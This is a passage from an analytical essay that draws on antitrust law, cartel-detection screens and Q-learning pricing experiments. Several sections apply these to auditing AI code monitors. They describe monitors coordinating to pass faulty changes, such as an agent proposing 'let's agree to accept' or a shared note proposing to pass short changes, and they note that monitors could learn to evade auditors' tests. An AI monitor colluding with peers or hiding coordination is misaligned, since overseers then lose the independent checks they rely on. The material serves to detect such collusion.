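European Union law prohibits both agreements between competitors and "concerted practices". In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the EU's Court of Justice defined a concerted practice as coordination that stops short of an agreement but knowingly substitutes "practical cooperation" for the risks of competition. Dye makers had raised their prices three times between 1964 and 1967, almost simultaneously and by matching percentages. The Court held that parallel conduct can be strong evidence of a concerted practice but is not one in itself. It gave weight to the fact that the producers had announced the later increases in advance, which let each see how the others reacted before the new prices took effect.

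In *Wood Pulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that when parallel conduct is the only evidence, it proves a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains it. The European Commission had inferred a concerted practice from pulp producers' quarterly price announcements, which were nearly simultaneous and nearly identical. The Court commissioned its own economic experts, who found ordinary explanations. Customers wanted early notice of prices, news travelled fast in the trade, and the market had few enough large sellers for prices to move together. The Court annulled the Commission's finding.

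Evidence of contact makes the authority's task much easier. In *Eturas* (2016), Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a shared booking platform. The platform's administrator sent them a message through its internal mail announcing a 3 percent cap on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the cap. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra steps. The Court held that if an agency knew of the message, a court may presume that it took part in a concerted practice. The agency can rebut the presumption by openly distancing itself, by reporting the message to the authorities, or with other evidence, such as a record of systematically giving larger discounts. The fact that the message was sent does not by itself prove that an agency read it, although a court may weigh that fact with other evidence.

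### Whether the line is in the right place

Donald Turner, who later headed the US Justice Department's antitrust division, gave the classic defence of the American rule in a 1962 article. He argued that where there are few sellers, no sensible firm can set a price without considering how its rivals will react. A court that ordered a firm to ignore its rivals would be ordering it to act irrationally, and nobody could tell what counted as compliance unless the court set the price itself. Turner thought the remedy for such markets was to break up the firms.

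Posner replied in 1969 that interdependence does not force anyone to charge a high price. A seller can always gain in the short run by undercutting its rivals, so holding back is a choice. When one firm raises its price and the others follow, he argued, the first has in effect made an offer and the others have accepted it by their actions, so courts could treat this as an agreement under the existing statute. Penalties would deter sellers from making that choice, and judges would not need to prescribe prices.

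As a judge in the text-messaging case, Posner took Turner's side. He asked how a seller in a concentrated market would know what to charge if matching its rivals' prices were illegal. A newcomer that adopted the going price would be breaking the law, he argued, which might discourage the entry that brings prices down. Firms might have to pursue each other's most passive customers to prove that they were competing. Antitrust law would come to resemble the price regulation of public utilities, which had largely been abolished by then. Panner (2018), who had represented Verizon in the case, suggests with some irony that praise from a later scholar, Louis Kaplow, put Posner off.

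Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, would drop the agreement requirement. In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013) he argues that a high price harms customers equally whether or not the sellers talked. Firms also need the least communication in markets where coordination is easiest, so the present rule is most lenient where it should probably be strictest. He would have courts decide whether firms are pricing as a group, and weigh the benefit of deterring such pricing against the risk of penalising innocent conduct.

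Critics usually reply that a high price may reflect costs, demand or product quality rather than collusion, and that outsiders cannot reliably tell which. Kaplow answers that courts already estimate competitive prices when they calculate the damages a cartel owes. This shows that the task is possible, but it does not address the risk of mistakes. Underestimating the competitive price could condemn an innocent defendant under Kaplow's rule, whereas the same error in a damages calculation only increases what a guilty defendant owes.

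### When competitors use the same software

Pricing software raises new questions under the old rule, because a shared program can connect competitors that never contact each other. Lawyers describe such arrangements as a wheel, with the software company as the hub, its customers as the spokes, and an agreement among the customers as the rim. Sharing the software without that rim is not a price-fixing agreement among the competitors.

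Two federal appeals courts have considered cases about Cendyn, whose software recommends room rates to casino hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels in August 2025. The guests had abandoned their claim that the hotels agreed among themselves, and argued only that the hotels' separate software licences had together raised prices. The judges compared the software to a market-research firm that several hotels hire independently. The hotels all learn the same things about their customers, but each has as much incentive as before to compete for business. The guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the judges noted that such sharing might have changed their analysis. They also did not decide how the law treats a firm that gives an outsider binding control over its prices.

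The Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' petition, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* reported in April 2026. The main complaint in the American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion* is that the Ninth Circuit panel's ruling exempts shared pricing software from the usual inquiry into whether an agreement harms competition.

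In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), the Third Circuit let guests of Atlantic City hotels pursue the claim that the Las Vegas guests had dropped. The Atlantic City guests alleged that Cendyn's software drew on every hotel's non-public rates and occupancy, that each hotel knew the others' data was used this way, and that the hotels accepted 90 percent of the software's recommendations. Cendyn also allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' room revenue rose by about 22 percent while occupancy fell by 8 percent. Casino hotels earn most of their money from gambling, so they have a special reason to cut rates when rooms are empty. The judges wrote that they could "think of no other explanation" than collusion for the hotels' failure to do so.

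That remark seems too confident. In the Las Vegas case, the Ninth Circuit considered a similar shift from filling rooms to charging more for them, and saw nothing suspicious in a firm trying to maximise its profit. The Atlantic City judges decided only that the allegations are plausible. They did not require the guests to explain how proprietary software works before seeing any of it, and noted that the burden would rise at the next stage. The text-messaging plaintiffs also got past a motion to dismiss, but lost at summary judgment.

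Lawyers disagree about how far the two decisions conflict. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, see a possible split between the courts. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino Hotels* puts more weight on the fact that the Las Vegas judges never ruled on an agreement among the hotels. The cases also differ on the alleged pooling of confidential data. Holland & Knight (2026) find that trial courts had already been dismissing claims that did not allege such pooling.

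One point of comparison is the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. As Reinhart's *From the Strip to SCOTUS* recounts, the Justice Department accused the company of coordinating prices across the rental market. The settlement that the department announced in November 2025 deals mainly with data. RealPage's software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a current rent, and it may train on such data only once it is at least 12 months old. The company must also remove or redesign features that kept rents from falling or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a human monitor appointed by the court.

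### New statutes on pricing algorithms

The California Legislature's *AB 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing an algorithm shared by competitors as part of a conspiracy, which was already illegal. It also newly prohibits anyone who uses or distributes a shared algorithm from coercing another person into adopting its recommended price, according to the statutory text in Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025). A California State Assembly committee's analysis describes a much broader earlier draft, which covered anyone who used such an algorithm and knew, or should have known, that another seller of similar products used it too. That version could have outlawed the independent purchases that the Ninth Circuit allowed.

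AB 325 also changes what a complaint must contain, and Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* notes that this applies to every collusion claim under California's main antitrust statute. A plaintiff must make a conspiracy plausible, but no longer has to allege "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". This departs less from *Twombly* than the committee notes imply by presenting it as a rejection of that case, because Souter also required only plausibility at this stage and cited the stricter phrase as a rule about proof. AB 325 prevents judges from demanding trial-level evidence from a plaintiff who has not yet seen the defendant's files. Whether federal courts will apply the California rule is an open question, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

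New York passed its own law on algorithmic rent-setting in 2025. A federal court has since blocked part of it on constitutional grounds, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November.

Rules of this kind also face a mathematical objection. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) study algorithms that play a game repeatedly and learn only from their own payoffs. They call an outcome free of valuable information if no player earns more than it would have by always taking its best single action. They prove that for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which the record of play never approaches such an outcome. The players' choices become correlated, and at least one player profits from the correlation even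 though the players have exchanged no messages.

Hartline and colleagues conclude that banning implicit information exchange would effectively ban effective learning, and they name the California and New York laws among their targets. The theorem shows that this holds in some games but doesn't establish that it holds in every market, and they cite research in which learning algorithms settle on the standard competitive outcome in certain pricing games. Their criticism also fits California's AB 325 poorly, because the final version requires either a conspiracy or coercion.

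### How the legal categories apply to monitors

The legal line and the auditor's line fall in different places:

| Conduct | US law (Sherman Act, section 1) | EU law | Audit of monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One party proposes a common course and the others accept | Illegal if it fixes prices | Illegal if it fixes prices | Collusion if it defeats the overseer's aims |
| One party reveals its plans and the others promise nothing | Possible evidence of agreement | Often an illegal concerted practice | Collusion if the others adjust to the plans and defeat the overseer's aims |
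| Each adapts to the others without any contact | Legal | Legal | Collusion if it defeats the overseer's aims |
| All act alike because of common causes | Legal | Legal | Convergence |

The Gemini agent's "let's agree to accept" message in Cahyono's experiment is the nearest thing to a communicated commitment among monitors. Under *Interstate Circuit*, going along with a known proposal can count as accepting it, so the agent's partner may not have needed to reply. But a film distributor in that case stood to lose business if it complied alone, whereas the reward in Cahyono's experiment usually favoured accepting whatever the partner did. Acceptance after a proposal is stronger evidence of agreement if the agent had been rejecting similar work before it, or if accepting would have left the agent worse off without its partner's cooperation.

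*Eturas* is a useful guide to shared workspaces. Suppose one monitor leaves a note in a common file proposing that all of them pass any change shorter than 50 lines. The auditor first has to establish which monitors received the note. Complete logs give the auditor an advantage over the Lithuanian court, because they show exactly what text each model had in its input. A monitor that reported the note to the overseer, or went on rejecting faulty short changes, has distanced itself. But if the operator's own software wrote the note, a monitor that followed it may have been obeying instructions.

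The hotel cases are a useful guide when monitors share a tool. If two monitors consult the same security scanner, both will miss what the scanner misses. This is convergence, much like that of the hotels that hired the same research firm. The situation is different if the tool uses one monitor's draft verdict in its advice to the other, because the tool is then passing information between them. An operator can usually check which is happening by tracing the tool's data, without the years of discovery that a court case requires.

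Some of the best arguments for leaving tacit coordination legal are weaker when applied to AI monitors. Turner objected that nobody can sensibly order rivals to ignore each other, but an operator can hide each monitor's verdicts from the other and stop rewarding them for agreeing. Posner feared that courts would have to decide how vigorously firms must compete, but an auditor who plants a fault already knows the right verdict. An auditor can therefore go further than American courts and treat tacit coordination as a violation, as Kaplow would for firms.

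There is still a risk of condemning the innocent. Under the *Wood Pulp* standard, the 60 shared misses in the earlier example would not prove an agreement if differences in difficulty explained them all. Even the 32 that difficulty did not explain in case B would not be enough, because an unrecorded feature of the items could plausibly account for them. Courts can offer little help in telling tacit coordination from convergence, since both are legal and judges seldom have to distinguish them.

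### Copies of one model under one operator

A firm cannot conspire with itself. In *Copperweld v. Independence Tube* (1984), the Supreme Court extended this principle to a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary, because the two have a single set of interests and the parent can take full control at any time. Several copies of one model under one operator look even more like a single firm, because they share their weights and the operator can rewrite their instructions or shut them down. If antitrust law applied to them, it would probably treat any arrangement among them as one company's internal business.

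The reason for the rule, however, suggests that two monitors with the same owner can collude. Section 1 protects what the Third Circuit, borrowing from *Copperweld*, calls "independent centers of decision-making". A parent and its subsidiary were never independent, so the market loses no independent decision-maker when they cooperate. An operator that installs a second monitor does so to get a second judgment, and loses it if the two coordinate. *Copperweld* also assumes that a subsidiary serves its parent's interests, whereas colluding monitors do not serve their owner's. They are more like two employees who cover for each other, and some American courts allow conspiracy claims against employees of the same company who act for a personal stake.

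Ownership is a poor test of whether monitors count as separate decision-makers. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court looked instead at how the parties operate, and held that 32 separately owned teams could conspire even though they licensed their logos through a single joint company. By the same reasoning, two copies of a model that an operator runs in isolation to obtain separate verdicts should count as two decision-makers if they start to coordinate. If they make the same errors without coordinating, the operator has had little more than one decision-maker all along. Monitors from different operators would be separate parties in law, but if both run on the same model, their verdicts may be no more independent than those of two copies in one company.

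## The tests competition authorities apply to prices and bids

American courts infer an agreement only from evidence beyond parallel conduct, and lawyers call each piece of this evidence a plus factor. Leslie (2023) explains in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* that a plaintiff usually needs several plus factors, but no particular one is required. Economists have added screens, statistical tests that flag prices or bids for closer investigation but do not prove a violation.

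### How much each plus factor is worth

Kovacic and colleagues object that courts list plus factors without ranking them. They propose ranking each factor by how many times more likely it is with explicit collusion than without. This is the likelihood ratio used earlier, except that tacit coordination counts as innocent, as it does in court.

Motive is probably the weakest factor. Sellers in any concentrated market would profit from higher prices, so a motive exists whether or not they conspire. The absence of a motive is more informative, as in the text-messaging case.

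Conduct is against a firm's self-interest if it would cost the firm money unless its rivals did the same. Kovacic and colleagues show with an example why such conduct is often ambiguous. Two firms make the same product for $10 a unit and publicly announce their prices in every period. Their combined profit would be highest if both charged $25. One firm announces $25 and loses all its sales to the other, but keeps announcing $25 until the other follows. When one of them later tries $24.50, the other drops to $10 for many periods before returning to $25. Charging $25 alone was against the first firm's self-interest, but the firms communicated only through their prices.

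The example assumes passive buyers. A large industrial buyer might offer one seller a long contract at $22.50, or falsely claim that the other seller had made it a secret offer. Kovacic and colleagues doubt that the $25 price could survive such pressure unless the sellers also talked or paid each other. In the 1990s Roche and BASF were the only producers of one vitamin A product, yet they still needed an explicit agreement to reach monopoly prices.

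Some sacrifices are much harder to explain without collusion. For example, firms that sell near-identical products sometimes stop rewarding sales staff for winning market share and start rewarding them for keeping prices up. A firm that did this alone would quickly lose customers. Kovacic and colleagues suppose that this change occurs in 15 percent of cartels but only 0.1 percent of other markets, which gives it a strength of 150 as evidence. It would raise the probability of a cartel from 25 percent to 98 percent. Stable market shares are far weaker evidence. If they occur in two thirds of cartels and one fifth of other markets, their strength is 3.3, and they would raise the same 25 percent probability only to 53 percent.

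These figures are illustrative, and real ones would be hard to get. Kovacic and colleagues point out that the files of prosecuted cartels cover only cartels that were caught and include no markets without collusion.

An opportunity to communicate is usually weak evidence of collusion, because competitors meet at trade associations for lawful reasons. The evidence is stronger when intensive contact comes just before a complicated change that all the firms make together.

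An abrupt change is informative only once the investigator has ruled out a market cause. Firms normally cut output in a recession, but a group that cuts output while demand and prices are high is turning away profitable sales. In some industries, firms' shares of production are stable even without collusion. Makers of linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run their machines at one speed almost all year, so their shares hardly move.

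The exchange of private information is usually the strongest of these factors. A seller would like to know its rival's customers, prices and quantities, but a rival acting independently has no reason to reveal them, because the seller could use them to underbid it. Kovacic and colleagues therefore include such knowledge among their "super plus factors", which rarely appear without collusion.

Weaker factors can add up. From even odds, two factors with a strength of 4 each raise the probability of collusion to 94 percent if they are independent. If a single innocent cause could produce both, the second adds little evidence.

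Auditors of monitors should rank the factors differently than courts do. In court, conduct against self-interest is often weak evidence of an agreement, because tacit coordination can also produce it. It is more useful to an auditor, because monitors that only share a blind spot are not acting against their own interests.

### Prices that vary too little

In the 1970s the US Justice Department set up a unit to investigate government auctions in which firms had submitted identical bids. In six years it uncovered no conspiracies. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005) recount this in *A Variance Screen for Collusion* and propose looking instead for prices that move too little. They compared the prices a US military supply centre in Philadelphia paid for frozen perch before and after a bid-rigging conspiracy collapsed in 1988.

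| | During the conspiracy | After the collapse | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per pound | $3.54 | $2.97 | −16% |
| Standard deviation of price | $0.078 | $0.283 | +263% |
| Standard deviation of cost | $0.114 | $0.173 | +52% |

The cost of fresh perch also became more variable, but not nearly enough to explain the increase in price variability. According to theory, cartel prices are steady because members find it difficult to coordinate every change, and because they may pass on only part of a change in cost to avoid making customers suspicious.

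The screen relies on honest firms changing their prices when their costs change. An honest firm will look suspicious if its costs are steady, or if a head office sets its prices and changes them less often.

Abrantes-Metz and colleagues then applied the screen to 279 petrol stations around Louisville, Kentucky, using prices from 1996 to 2002. They looked for clusters of neighbouring stations with high prices and little variation, and found none. Relative to each station's average, prices at the most variable station varied only about one and a half times as much as prices at the least variable, whereas the perch price had become more than four times as variable. They accept that the stations may have been competing or that the screen may have missed collusion.

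### Bids that costs do not explain

Contractors' honest bids depend on factors that affect their costs, such as the distance to the site. Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, used this to study a ring of firms that bid for state highway contracts. On most jobs several ring members bid, but only one bid seriously and the others submitted higher, phony bids. Porter and Zona fitted one statistical model to the identity of the lowest bidder and another to the ranking of all the bids. If every bid is honest, costs should have the same influence in both models. Costs helped explain the ranking of bids from firms outside the ring, but the ranking of the ring's higher bids was unrelated to costs.

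This test assumes that honest losing bidders price a job as carefully as winners do. A busy firm that submits a token high bid to stay on good terms with the buyer would fail the test without colluding. The test also works better as proof than as a screen, because the investigator must already know which firms to suspect.

The method in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) does not require a list of suspected firms. Bajari and Ye studied bids on 138 contracts in Minnesota, North Dakota and South Dakota for seal coating (covering a road with oil and crushed stone to make it last longer). They predicted each bid from the firm's distance to the site, its workload, its experience in the state and the position of its rivals.

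They then tested the bids for conditional independence and exchangeability. Conditional independence requires the unexplained parts of two honest firms' bids to be unrelated. Exchangeability requires honest firms to respond in the same way to the same costs, so a firm's bid does not depend on who its rivals are once their costs are taken into account.

Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the test of conditional independence at the 5 percent level, when about one would be expected to fail by chance. Three of the four pairs seldom met. The fourth, firms 2 and 4, had met 67 times, and the unexplained parts of their bids had a correlation of −0.52. A negative correlation fits phony bidding, in which one firm bids high when the other bids low. Firms 2 and 5, which had met 76 times, failed the test of exchangeability. Courts had punished the owners of both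 firms for rigging bids together in the 1980s.

Even so, Bajari and Ye concluded that the firms were probably competing. They asked two contractors with more than 50 years of combined experience what profit margins were realistic in the trade. Collusion could explain the bids only if margins were much higher than the contractors thought plausible, so the calculated probability of competition was close to 1. That conclusion depends on the contractors' judgement, and Bajari and Ye do not treat it as definitive.

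A missing cost variable can make innocent firms fail these tests. In Bajari and Ye's first attempt, many pairs of firms failed. They described the pattern to contractors, who replied that it matters how well a firm knows a state's regulations. After Bajari and Ye added a measure of local experience, few pairs failed.

A cartel can also pass these tests. If each member calculates the bid it would make under competition and multiplies it by 1.1, the bids are still independent and exchangeable. Bajari and Ye prove that if the firms' observable costs never vary, bids that look competitive could equally have come from a cartel of some of the bidders. An auditor can avoid this second problem by varying the items that the monitors check.

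### Winning bids that stand alone

The tests of Porter and Zona and of Bajari and Ye depend on measuring costs. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the gap between the winning bid and the others. It reports surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one in Japanese procurement auctions.

Suppose a firm wins many contracts at about $1 million each, and the next bid is always at least $30,000 higher. The firm could have added $20,000 to every winning bid and still won every contract. This gap is suspicious because a competitive firm would normally notice it and raise its bids. A cartel has a reason to leave the gap, because the designated winner is safe only if the other members bid well above it.

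The investigator does not need to know what the firms knew about each other's costs, because in its extreme form the pattern is inconsistent with competition whatever information the bidders had. But the test assumes that honest firms try to maximise profit and have a realistic idea of how often a higher bid would lose. A newcomer that adds a fixed percentage to its costs might forgo profit without colluding.

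Chassang and colleagues' test detects a gap between bids, whereas variance screens in auctions look for bids that lie too close together. A cartel that spreads out its bids to escape a variance screen may therefore create the gap that this test detects.

Cartels also take turns winning, or leave each contract to the firm that already holds it. Honest markets can show the same patterns, since a firm that has just won a job has less spare capacity and an incumbent may have lower costs. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. Among honest bidders, either firm could win a near tie, so the two groups should be similar. If the narrow winners are far more likely to be incumbents, lower costs are not a good explanation.

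### Abrupt changes and German petrol prices

A structural break is a lasting change in how a market behaves. One occurred in the timing of price announcements under the vitamins cartel. Kovacic and colleagues report that about half of the announcements came well before the new prices took effect, compared with 5 percent in an earlier period when collusion was unlikely. Announcing early let the cartel test for buyer resistance and withdraw an increase before it disturbed the members' market shares.

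Harrington warns in *Detecting Cartels* (2004) that a break may result from the start of a cartel or from some other change. The consultancy Oxera (2018) notes that new technology or a competitor's exit can make a market look collusive, and that tacit collusion can leave the same patterns as explicit collusion.

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues used structural breaks to infer which German petrol stations had adopted pricing software, because they had no record of which ones used it. The software became widely available to stations in 2017. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price, how large its price changes were and how quickly it reacted to rivals. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted at about the same time.

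Margins rose at stations that adopted pricing algorithms if they had local competitors, but not if they had none. Where only two stations competed, margins stayed about the same if one adopted. If both did, they rose by 28 percent in the 2020 version of the study. The rise began about a year after both had adopted, as one would expect if the algorithms had to learn how to keep prices high.

Stations might have adopted the software because they expected margins to rise anyway. To reduce this problem, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether the station itself would adopt. This makes it more credible that the software caused the increase, but it does not show how, because the data include prices but no messages, contracts or code. Prices would look much the same whether the owners had agreed to adopt the software or two algorithms bought independently had learned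 to coordinate tacitly.

Harrington (2024) proposes a test of whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt an outside developer's algorithm. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The German results suggest that prices could also rise with adoption when firms buy independently and their algorithms then learn to coordinate, so innocent buyers might fail the test.

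### What authorities do with a flag

Harrington divides an investigation into screening, verification and prosecution. Screening picks out markets that deserve a closer look. Verification means trying to rule out competition as an explanation, which takes far more data on costs and demand. Economic evidence is usually not enough for prosecution in the United States without some evidence of coordination.

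A screen is not enough to prove a case on its own, partly because most markets have no cartel. Suppose one market in 100 has a cartel, and a screen flags 80 percent of cartels and 5 percent of honest markets. Only about one flagged market in seven would then have a cartel. Harrington is especially sceptical of screens that check only for conditions that favour collusion, such as few firms and a uniform product, because most markets that meet those conditions are probably honest. The Dutch authority reportedly had some success with such screens, including in the shrimp industry, but Harrington had also heard that cartels might be unusually common in the Netherlands.

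Many flags turn out to have ordinary causes. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission monitored petrol prices for unusual increases, but the increases it had found by 2005 were either brief or had obvious explanations, such as a broken pipeline.

Authorities have historically learned of most cartels from firms that confess. Abrantes-Metz and Bajari note in *Screens for Conspiracies and Their Multiple Applications* that American and European authorities have relied on leniency programmes, which spare or reduce the punishment of these firms. Idowu and colleagues recount that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. The other manufacturers in that case received fines of €2.93 billion. Screens can support such programmes, because a firm that fears detection has more reason to confess before its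 partners do.

Screens have also led to investigations. Switzerland's competition authority began developing screens in 2008 and chose one that needs only data a procurement office already holds, because asking the firms for data would have warned them to destroy evidence. The authority investigated a group of road builders that the screen flagged, and fined them in 2016. The *Wall Street Journal* published a screen in 2008 suggesting manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks helped to set, before the official investigations began (Abrantes-Metz, 2014, *Recent Successes of Screens for Conspiracies and Manipulations*).

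The OECD's *Guidelines for Fighting Bid Rigging in Public Procurement* (2009) also call for secrecy. Officials who notice suspicious bids should keep the documents, contact the competition authority and avoid discussing their concerns with the bidders. The authority can then search offices for messages and records before anyone removes them.

Firms that know about a screen may learn to pass it. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed Japanese firms after an intervention by the authorities. The later bids passed a test for bid rigging, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had started to hide it. Auditors of AI monitors could face the same problem if the monitors learn from the auditors' tests.

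### Two of the tests applied to monitors

A monitor rewarded for accuracy acts against its interest when it passes a fault it can recognise. Similarly, *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) suggests that a firm may be acting against its own interest if it gives up predictive accuracy to match a competitor's predictions.

An auditor can look for such a sacrifice by testing a monitor alone on faults it failed to flag when working with its partner. Suppose the monitor flags a certain fault in 19 of 20 runs alone, but in only 4 of 20 with the partner. A blind spot cannot explain that difference, because the monitor usually detects the fault when it runs alone.

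The auditor still has to check what the monitor gains by passing the item. If the operator also rewards agreement or speed, passing may be in the monitor's interest and therefore not a sacrifice. The partner's presence could also affect accuracy without any collusion. Its comments make the input longer, and a mistaken but sincere comment might persuade the monitor that the code is safe. The auditor can test for the effect of length by replacing the comments with unrelated text of the same length, and for persuasion by presenting the partner's reasons as an anonymous note. If the monitor passes the fault only when it knows that its partner is involved, collusion becomes a more likely explanation.

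If shared misses jump after two monitors gain a common memory, or after one gets a new partner, the jump is a structural break. Suppose a pair shares about 30 misses in each monthly test of 1,000 planted faults, then 60 in the month after the operator gives it a common memory. A model update or a harder set of faults that month could also have caused the rise. Comparable pairs without a common memory provide a check. If their shared misses rose from 30 to 42 on the same faults, the memory can account for only about 18 of the 30 extra misses.

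An operator can improve on this comparison by choosing at random which pairs receive a memory, whereas competition authorities have to wait for a market to change. With enough pairs, random choice can show that the memory caused the extra misses. The misses might still come from convergence rather than collusion, since a wrong note in the memory, such as a claim that a certain library is always safe, would mislead both monitors in the same way. Removing only that note would show how many of the extra misses it caused.

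## Pricing experiments with Q-learning: high prices without communication

In a simulated market, researchers write the sellers' code themselves, so they know that the sellers exchange no messages and can read off what each seller would do in any situation. The researchers who studied German petrol stations saw only prices. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, in which pairs of simple learning algorithms set prices against each other. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, but prices almost always ended up above the competitive level.

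### How Q-learning works

The sellers used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with one number for every combination of situation and action. The number, or Q-value, estimates the total profit, now and in future, from taking that action in that situation. After each period the algorithm corrects one entry, the one for the action it has just taken:

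new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + δ × highest Q-value in s′]

Here s is the situation, a is the action and s′ is the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets the weight of new experience, and the discount factor δ sets how much next period's profit counts today. Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the seller has just earned 0.322, and the best entry in the new situation is 6.20. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the new estimate is 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × (0.322 + 0.95 × 6.20), or about 6.03. Every other entry stays the same, even if it is out of date.

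The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but it sometimes picks one at random to learn about the others, which is called exploration. A single Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best policy if it explores enough, but this isn't guaranteed when two Q-learners share a market, because each changes the other's environment as it learns.

### The market and the collusion index

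In Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to make. Each period, both choose from the same 15 prices, ranging from 1.43 to 1.97. A seller remembers only the two prices from the previous period, so it can face 225 situations, and its Q-table has 3,375 entries, one for each price in each situation. The chance that a seller picks its price at random falls over time, to 67 percent after 100,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

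Demand follows a logit formula, a standard way to model how customers divide between similar products:

seller 1's sales = x₁ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + 1), where x = e^((2 − price) ÷ 0.25)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the option of buying nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.473 (competitive) | 0.223 | 0.223 |
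| Both charge 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| Both charge 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.60, seller 2 charges 1.775 | 0.353 | 0.227 |

At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price. The monopoly price gives the highest combined profit. High prices need an explanation because when both sellers charge 1.775, either could raise its profit by about 10 percent, for at least one period, by undercutting the other (last row).

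The collusion index measures how far prices have moved from the competitive level (0) towards the monopoly level (1). Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers, whose prices settled at about 1.775 on average:

collusion index = (1.775 − 1.473) ÷ (1.925 − 1.473) ≈ 0.67

Calvano and colleagues use the same formula with profits in place of prices. Two sellers charging 1.775 then score about 0.87, because profit hardly rises as the price nears the monopoly level. Published figures are comparable only if they use the same version of the formula.

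Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and speed at which exploration fades. A session ended when neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods, which often took several hundred thousand periods or more. The profit index averaged between 70 and 90 percent across the combinations, and 85 percent in the one they studied most closely. Both sellers settled on the same constant price in only about a quarter of those sessions. The rest ended with unequal prices, repeating cycles or both.

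### What happens after a forced price cut

High prices could just mean that the algorithms had learned badly. To test this, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to undercut the other for a single period. The other seller cut its own price in the next period. Where both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped its price to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 percent of cases, the seller that undercut its rival lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

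Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as reward and punishment. Each seller earns a good profit as long as it keeps its price up and suffers a price war if it doesn't. After a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again. If prices were merely drifting back to a resting point, there would be no obvious reason for them to move further away first. Prices were also higher in settings where the rival responded more harshly (correlation 0.76).

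Two control experiments suggest that the high prices depend on the threat of punishment. Sellers with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and their profits were only slightly higher than the coarse price grid would produce by itself. A price war also does little to deter sellers that give future profits little weight. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit index fell to 16 percent, and the grid could account for about 12 of those 16 points.

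### How prices can stay high without punishment

Other researchers have found ways for independent learners to arrive at high prices without any threat of a price war.

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, attribute the problem to prices that sellers leave untested. A standard Q-learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged. If a low price does badly once, perhaps because the rival charged even less, the poor estimate remains until the seller tries that price again. The seller may never do so, and may settle on a high price without discovering that undercutting would now be more profitable. Asker and colleagues compared this with sellers that also work out, after every period, what each other price would have earned. At the prices in the table above, such a seller would calculate that charging 1.60 would earn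 0.353, more than the 0.322 it currently earns. In their market, standard Q-learning could bring prices close to the monopoly level, while updating the estimates for all prices could bring competitive prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two sellers' errors can become linked. Suppose two sellers have no memory and can charge only a high price or a low one. While both charge the high price, their estimates of its value rise. Then one seller tries the low price at random, earns more and switches to it, and the other soon follows. Profits are then poor, so both sellers' estimates for the low price fall. They now seldom charge the high price, so their estimates for it barely change and still reflect a time when the rival's price was high too. Once the low price looks worse than the high one, both sellers switch back at nearly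 the same moment, and the cycle repeats. Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. They prove that it disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed.

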